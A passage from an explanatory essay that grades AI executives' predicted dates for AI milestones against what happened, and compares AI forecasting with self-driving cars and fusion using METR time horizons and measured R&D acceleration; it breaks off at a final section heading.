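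Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing large programs without bugs and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

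The bet is more informative than most executives' dates because both men agreed on the tasks in advance and the odds show how confident Brundage was. But its stakes are small compared with the money an executive can raise by giving an early date, and few executives have agreed to anything similar. The bet and Musk's forecast that driverless Teslas will work everywhere on Earth both come due at the end of 2027.

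## AI executives' predictions since 2019

AI executives have rarely bet money on their predicted dates, but some of those dates have now passed. Each of the eleven predictions below comes from a company that builds AI or from its head. Each named a date or period ending by December 2026 and described something outsiders could try to check. Most are well known, so bold predictions are probably over-represented, as they were among the self-driving dates.

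A strict reading holds the speaker to every word. A lenient reading takes the most favourable meaning a reasonable listener could have heard.

| Who and when | Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI is vastly smarter than people in less than five years | Missed | Missed |
| Sam Altman, March 2021 | Within five years, programs that can think read legal documents and give medical advice | Unclear: no test for "think" | Met about three years early |
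| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Unclear: no agreed test | Met |
| Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | Open until 31 December | Cannot fail, because "could" allows any later date |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Missed | Met, in software |
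| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, January 2025 | Meta and others probably have AI in 2025 that can effectively be a mid-level engineer | Missed | Met late in the year, for some work |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level in 2025 | Unclear: Anthropic could not rule it out | Met in May 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed | Four to five months late, at Anthropic |
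| Altman, June 2025 | AI that can work out new insights likely arrives in 2026 | Met | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Unclear: OpenAI did the scoring | Met |

On a strict reading, one of the eleven predictions clearly came true on time and five failed. On a lenient reading, seven came true on time and only Musk's two failed outright. Much of the difference comes from hedges such as "may", "could" and "effectively", which let a speaker claim success without having committed to a definite claim.

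Musk's two predictions were wrong on any ordinary reading. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but several teenage contestants scored the full 42. Musk may have had in mind AI's factual knowledge, which already exceeded any person's, but few listeners would call that being smarter than everyone alive.

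Altman's prediction about agents is harder to score. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4%, but 5.7% is still too little to have changed what most companies produced, though software companies were an exception. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October 2026, banks including JPMorgan Chase were still refusing to let customers use AI agents to access their accounts.

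Whether Zuckerberg's prediction came true depends on whether a mid-level engineer's job is only to write code to someone else's instructions or also includes working alone for days on a loosely described problem. By November 2025, AI was writing code to instructions for some engineers, but it was well short of that kind of independent work. According to Todd, even in April 2026 the longest software tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time were ones that would take a human expert about three hours.

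Amodei's 2023 prediction has a similar problem. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute typed conversations, but Amodei's prediction was about a conversation lasting an hour.

### One in five, or slightly early?

Two people can score executives' predictions in good faith and form opposite impressions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. AI executives made three of the four missed predictions (Amodei on code, Musk on the end of 2025 and Altman on agents). The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, which he made as a scientist.

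Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the previous 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The main exception was company leaders, who he thought were only a little too optimistic. He judged that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well", which is a slippage ratio of between 1 and 3.

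The two assessments are compatible. The Ledger marks a prediction as missed whether it comes true four months late or never, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also says it logs "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be among the least careful. Todd's rule is more useful to someone planning around a date, but it is based on a short period in which AI progressed unusually fast.

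### Dates that proved too late

AI capabilities have occasionally arrived sooner than executives expected. In March 2021 Altman predicted that within five years "programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4 could do both, with mistakes, two years later, a slippage ratio of 0.4. Altman didn't say these programs would replace lawyers, but readers who interpret "programs that can think" that way would dispute the ratio.

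Revenue is a clearer example because a company can count it. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's internal goal for the end of 2026 was a yearly rate of $20 billion to $26 billion. Todd writes that the company's yearly rate was around $65 billion by September 2026. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the leading company at $38 billion that month. Anthropic's goal wasn't a public forecast, though, and a company may set an internal goal low so that it can beat it.

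Altman's June 2025 prediction of AI with new insights came true on time, and later results went well beyond it. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

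There are probably more examples like these that nobody collected. In the talk where Amodei made his famous prediction about code, he also made one that hardly anyone remembers. He said Anthropic's models might reach the third of the company's safety levels that year. A model at that level could help an unskilled person do things with biological, chemical or radiological weapons that currently take the equivalent of a PhD in virology. Two months later, Anthropic applied the third level's protections to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Anyone who counts only the prediction about code will think worse of Amodei's forecasting than someone who counts both.

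Amodei also said in that talk that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI to be earning billions of dollars, helping with programming and conversing like a person within five years. All of that happened, but this is his own memory of the forecast, and people tend to remember their accurate predictions better than their wrong ones.

### Ninety per cent of the code

People on both sides of the argument about AI executives cite Amodei's prediction about code. He made it on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, when asked how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He also said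 that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's code, but "a world where" suggests everyone's. Journalists interpreted the prediction differently. Business Insider wrote that AI could soon be writing all the code in "our software". The Information wrote in September 2025 that he had predicted AI would write 90% of "all code". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) narrowed the prediction to production code, the code in finished products.

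At the end of the six months, Amodei said that Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

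Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed even the narrower claim. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had talked to Anthropic employees and looked at three ways of counting:

- A minority of Anthropic's teams had AI writing about 90% of the lines they merged, meaning the lines they added to the company's shared code.
- Across the whole company, the share of merged lines was more like 50%.
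- Counting every piece of code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90%.

Redwood thought most people would take the prediction to be about merged code, so it judged the prediction false. It also considered it charitable to test the prediction at Anthropic, since the prediction looks much less accurate for the whole software industry. Companies that write a lot of routine code might conceivably use AI more than Anthropic does, but Anthropic has the easiest access to its own product and the most reason to use it.

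Redwood took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, with a 65% chance of success within six. It expected the true figure to be nine to fifteen months. It estimated that its own forecast would have earned "a little over 1 bit" more credit than Amodei's, where one bit means assigning twice the probability to what actually happened. On that reading, Amodei gave a miss a 35% chance, so Redwood's forecast would have given it a little more than 70%. That advantage is real but modest, and one more surprise could reverse it.

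Redwood was more troubled that Amodei didn't clearly admit the miss. It concluded that his offhand remarks about such figures deserve little trust unless Anthropic backs them up in a formal document. It also found that people often misquote him, for example by dropping the "may" from the second half of the prediction. It wanted executives to make more short-range predictions with clearer tests, and promised to praise those who did.

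In January 2026, three sources gave different figures for how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing. Tech Newsday reported on the 14th that Claude was writing more than 90% of the software behind new versions of Claude. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all his own code for over two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%. The spokesperson's range is the most careful of the three. If the true share was at the top of that range, the prediction came true at Anthropic after about ten and a half months, a slippage ratio of 1.8 against the six-month limit. This fits Redwood's estimate.

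Elsewhere the share was much lower. Nolan cites a study published in *Science* that month, which found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Such studies take a long time to publish, so the share was probably higher by then, but it was still far below 90%. If AI still writes less than 90% of the world's code, the ratio on that reading is at least 3.5.

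There is little doubt that AI now writes most code changes at Anthropic. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Even if people wrote all the changes in May and just as many in September, they would account for only about 8% of the September total.

The technology writer John Gruber put Amodei's prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. In *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026), he instead concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that his main mistake was making it sound too simple.

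The figure also implies a smaller productivity gain than it might suggest at first. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code, and AI takes over nine-tenths of that work without taking up any of her time. She saves 36% of the week, so she can do about 1.6 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.64), even though AI now writes 90% of her code. Redwood guessed that the real gain at that share would be less than twofold, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code that isn't worth much. One reader found this surprisingly low and expected at least a fourfold gain if the code was good enough to merge.

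### The research intern

OpenAI's automated research intern is the best evidence for trusting AI executives' dates, because the company named the month in advance and announced success within that month. In late October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had "internal goals" of having the intern in September 2026 and a researcher in March 2028. The intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's computing. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the post, in which Altman also warned, "We may totally fail at this goal". He had called the September date "plausible" on a livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

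So this was a target with an explicit warning attached, but it sounded firmer once OpenAI had met it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that on 29 September 2026 Altman told 2,500 developers the company had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months. If OpenAI had missed the date, it could have pointed to the warning.

OpenAI set the deadline, the name "intern" and the rough amount of computing power in October 2025. By March 2026, it had defined the intern more precisely as a system able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days, according to Heaven (2026) in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. That was still six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't choose the task length after seeing the results. But it never published a list of tasks, specified a required success rate or named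 an outside judge.

In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks. On 6 September OpenAI declared that it had met the goal. Its definition of the goal now also specified that the tasks were well defined and that people directed the work.

The announcement, by OpenAI, includes several figures on how much its researchers use AI agents:

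- The median researcher, ranked by use, went from using agents only modestly in January to more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
- Until June, agents worked fewer hours in total than the researchers did. By mid-August they worked about three times as many.
- Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.
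- Researchers asked one another for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came.

These figures show that OpenAI's researchers had changed how they worked, but most of the figures measure how much people used the agents, not how good the agents were. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that agents working three times as many hours as people doesn't mean they could do the work of three researchers for every one employed. OpenAI adds that its computing power had also grown a lot, which could explain some of the extra experiments.

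Success rates are more relevant. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads research on improving OpenAI's models after their initial training, said on 29 September that the models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Nobody had set a threshold for how much would be enough. That result would have met a 30% threshold but might have missed a 50% one. Unaided success may also be too hard a test, because human interns seldom finish a day's research without asking anyone a question.

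Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI assessed its own success, since it chose the target, defined "intern" and relied on its own measurements. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded at their tasks. None of this suggests that the claim is false, and OpenAI also reported unflattering results, including how often people had to step in. But the self-assessment makes the intern weaker evidence than an event like the Apollo landing, which anyone with a television could check.

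### Which way the dates moved

Self-driving dates mostly moved later as time passed. AI dates have moved in both directions, and most of the recent changes have been towards earlier arrival:

| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | How far the date moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: cars that drive themselves | December 2015: in about two years | December 2026: in 2027 | 10 years later |
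| Musk: AI smarter than any person | July 2020: by mid-2025 | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 1.5 to 2.5 years later |
| Hassabis: AGI | 2025: in five to ten years | October 2026: in two to three years | About 1 to 5 years earlier |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI that can replace a company's programmers | Early 2026: late 2029 | April 2026: mid-2028 | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group: superhuman AI | Before November 2026: 2031 | November 2026: about 2028 | About 3 years earlier |

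Musk has postponed his predicted date for AI, as he has his dates for self-driving cars, but much more slowly. His AI date hardly changed between 2020 and the end of 2024.

Amodei's 2023 and 2025 predictions were for different milestones. In August 2023 he was talking about two or three years until a system could hold its own in an hour's conversation. In March 2025 he said "two years, three years, maybe four" for a system as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. If both were dates for AGI, his date, too, would have slipped by at least as much as the time that had passed. But a builder who meets an easy milestone and then gives a date for a harder one hasn't postponed anything, which is a good reason to record each date with its definition.

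The changes in forecasts at Sentinel and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, matter more than the executives' own revisions, since neither group sells AI. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports Sentinel's change, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the AI Futures Project's. The project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors all wrote that it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

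They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. Their simplest extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

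After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which opened with a reminder that the group had promised to revise "in both directions", reports Kokotajlo's change from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, a slippage ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. That would be a small miss in any of the fields covered so far.

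Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters were right to change their forecasts but should have done so months earlier. He asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. If he is right, the executives knew something that outsiders discounted too heavily. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half, and he worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year.

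In November, outsiders moved their forecasts closer to the builders' dates, whereas people who discount those dates would expect outsiders to move further away as evidence came in. The revisions don't prove the builders right, because a forecast can move towards an executive's date without the milestone arriving by then. The outsiders also moved partly because Anthropic, one of the builders, had shown internal data to METR, which they trusted.

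### Dates still open

The most important predictions have yet to come due, and their milestones vary widely:

| Who | Date | What would have to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 | AI that does most or all of software engineering from start to finish |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI", which matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
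| Musk, January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any person |
| Amodei, March 2025 | 2027 to 2029 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote job, including tasks that take months |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | A "true automated AI researcher" |
| Altman, January 2025 | By January 2029, the end of President Trump's term | AGI, which he roughly described as AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do |
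| Hassabis, October 2026 | October 2028 to October 2029 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Musk, late 2024 | 2030 | AI more intelligent than all people combined |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Musk as "100%" sure of the last one. In March 2025, Amodei put his confidence at 70 or 80% and said people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

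Anthropic and Amodei gave different dates in the same month. The company told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while Amodei gave a timeline of two, three or perhaps four years in a talk. Their descriptions overlap so much that both probably refer to the same thing. Someone assessing the prediction next spring could therefore call it a failure based on the company's statement, or wait until 2029 based on Amodei's talk.

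OpenAI's next prediction has a clearer deadline but a less precise milestone. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes a system that could handle entire research projects on its own. That is much more demanding than the intern milestone, but OpenAI can still decide how large the projects must be and how often the system must succeed.

Anthropic's date will be the first serious test of a claim about AI in general. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of the date and tried to make the definition something observers could check. In October 2025, Redwood itself estimated that AI would fully automate research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032, though it thought a date before 2029 was plausible. It also worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a miss, and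 urged Anthropic to publish predictions for the next three to twelve months, such as how much AI would speed up its engineers.

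## How AI differs from self-driving and fusion

Anthropic's predicted date will arrive within months, but most of the others can't be checked for years. Anyone who wants to adjust those dates now has to use a slippage ratio from another field, which makes sense only if AI is late for the same reasons. People have proposed six differences that might make AI arrive earlier or later than the records of self-driving cars and fusion suggest.

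### How many miles prove a car safe

A chatbot can save its user time even if it gets one answer in ten wrong, but a self-driving car that mishandled one junction in ten would be too dangerous to use. Proving that a car is safe takes a lot of driving, because human drivers seldom kill anyone. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the American rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

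Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match that. If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as people, a company needs a death-free run so long that cars as dangerous as human drivers would manage it only 5% of the time:

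*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years for this, and a fleet of 10,000 would need six weeks. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take the smaller fleet about 225 years. Kalra concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test", but regulators may not want to allow wide use before they have the evidence.

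Waymo's fleet drives 3.9 million driverless miles a week, so it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Tesla's fleet would need more than nine years to do the same at the pace of its best week in October. A test based on injuries would be quicker. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for that test, and Waymo's fleet drives that far in a week.

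AI companies could launch chatbots without any such proof, so there is good reason to expect their launch dates to slip less than those for cars. Tesla has also sold a product that makes mistakes a person must watch for, but watching the road takes as long as driving, whereas a programmer can often check an hour's worth of AI-written code in a few minutes by running tests on it.

This advantage lasts only while AI's output is easy to check and someone checks it. An automated researcher that works alone for weeks has to be right much more often than a chatbot.

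### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent runs. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent should succeed four times in five.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth as long. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

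Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, its 50% horizon, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. It also reports that this horizon stays a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon as models improve. At that pace, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

Many jobs need better than 80%. METR's method assumes that an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

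1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Opus 4.6's two published horizons imply that *k* is about 0.6. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, and agents would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length nearly four years after reaching 50%. These 99% figures are only illustrative. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

An AI agent with a 50% success rate can also succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of that length always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks the agent always completes can safely delegate those.

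METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and a computer can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 129 days, they would trail the METR-based estimates by a little under two years, but Naam finds OpenAI's have grown more slowly.

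Because AI can be useful even when it makes mistakes, people can start using it with supervision sooner. This makes much less difference to when AI can work alone, and the dates executives give for that may slip for the same reason that dates for driverless cars did.

### Trends in AI and in fusion

AI forecasters can work from measured trends, which are a better basis for a forecast than a plan. They can plot the computing power that companies use and the length of the tasks that models complete, both of which have risen steadily for years. Nobody in 2015 had a similar way to plot how close a car was to driving everywhere.

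If horizons keep doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.6's figures, agents will reach these lengths of task on these dates:

| Task length for a human expert | Half the time | Four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | November 2029 |

The doubling time is uncertain. Metavert's range of 104 to 158 days would put the last date between early 2029 and autumn 2030.

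Several people have tested the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that size would move a date by only about five months.

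*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes tasks shorter than 30 minutes may make later progress look easier than it is.

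So far, forecasters who followed the trend have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after seeing Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She didn't take the estimate literally, because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

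Progress in fusion also followed a trend. Researchers track the triple product, which is a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu's 2022 review of fusion experiments charts its rise. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best tokamaks raised it roughly ten-thousandfold, doubling it about every two years. In 1996 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U set a record at about half of what a plasma needs to keep itself hot. One or two more doublings would have been enough, and anyone extending the trend would have expected them by about 2000.

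Instead, no tokamak beat the record in the next quarter century. Physicists still had ideas, but the next step needed a much bigger machine, ITER. They also knew exactly what value they had to reach, whereas nobody knows what time horizon, if any, amounts to AGI.

AI's trends may be just as vulnerable, because each step has taken more chips and money than the last. They are a good reason to trust AI forecasts for the next year or so more than forecasts for self-driving cars or fusion. They are much weaker support for a date that depends on the trend continuing for several doublings beyond what METR can measure.

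### Quick attempts and slow buildings

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Commonwealth tested its magnet in 2021 and still hasn't switched on SPARC. A technology that needs eight attempts to get right would take 20 months at one attempt every two and a half months, but 40 years at one every five years. An AI company therefore loses much less time to a mistaken plan than a fusion company does.

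Tesla can send new software to its cars over the internet whenever it likes, but Musk's dates for autonomy still slipped by years. Quick attempts help only if each one soon reveals what is wrong, and a rare event on the road may take millions of miles to turn up. AI models get quick feedback on mathematics and code, where a computer can check each attempt. But it may take months to learn whether a new line of research was worth pursuing.

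AI also depends on data centres, where companies train and run models. These need chips, transformers, permits and a connection to the grid. Once a company has used all the computing power it can get, its next large model has to wait for a construction project. These projects are more like power grids and fossil-fuel plants, which have some of the smallest overruns, than like nuclear plants. If a data centre planned to take two years takes 30% longer, the next model is delayed by about seven months.

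Fast iteration should help AI capabilities arrive sooner than fusion power. It is less clear that it gives AI an advantage over self-driving cars, because their builders could also change their software quickly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike self-driving cars and fusion reactors, AI models now do much of the work of making their successors. If this speeds up research, progress could keep accelerating.

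The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

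METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- It falls as low as 1.1 or rises to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests.
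- It drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than others do.
- The tests mostly have clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when Mythos appeared, in otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

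Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated the effect. METR, an outside evaluator, suspected that the company had claimed too little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR has also begun to test the effect by experiment. Its pilot trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models, but it comes from one task with an obvious score.

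### Could the speed-up run out?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from training on more computing power and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

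Better methods in turn require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so if computing power stays fixed, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in researchers' work. To improve methods two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people are poor judges of such speed-ups.

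Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the amount of computing power for experiments wouldn't have stayed fixed. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has every reason to buy more of it. In the model Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Researchers would have to work 7.4 times as fast to triple the pace with labour alone. If Anthropic also tripled its computing power for experiments, working three times as fast would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

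The dispute matters for dates because AI labour is cheap to copy, but a company has to buy chips and find power for them. If Tadepalli is right, how fast companies can build will limit the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

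Judgment could be another bottleneck. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI can run experiments but can't choose good ones, the pace of AI research will still depend partly on people.

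Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace. How soon it arrives depends on how long the speed-up lasts as well as how large it is:

| Pace of progress compared with before | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Double for one year, then back to normal | 5 years |
| 1.3 times as fast throughout | 4.6 years |
| Double throughout | 3 years |
| Double for one year, then four times as fast | 2 years |

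The use of AI to speed up AI research is the strongest reason to expect AI to arrive sooner than the records of cars and fusion imply. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI sooner than the executives say, because their forecasts mostly include it already. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher and Anthropic's business plan both depend on AI doing research, so those dates will slip if the speed-up fades.

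### What would count as AGI

When a fusion plant sells its first electricity, a meter will record it. Helion has made its own milestones vaguer, but anyone can still check the meter. AGI has no equivalent measure. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree even about intelligence and generality, the two ideas that make up the term.

AGI has no agreed definition, so a builder can declare it early and a critic can deny it for as long as machines do anything badly. OpenAI declared its "AGI era" 24 years before the median date forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who used a demanding definition. Much of that gap could remain even if everyone agreed on what AI would be able to do each year.

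AI builders could avoid much of this vagueness by forecasting narrower events. A medal at the Mathematical Olympiad or a company's revenue is as easy to verify as a fusion plant's connection to the grid. But passing one narrow test doesn't show that a machine is generally capable, as Deep Blue's win at chess showed. Because AGI is a vague milestone, a reasonable person could defend a wider range of dates for it, both earlier and later, but the vagueness is no reason to favor either.

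### From capability to use

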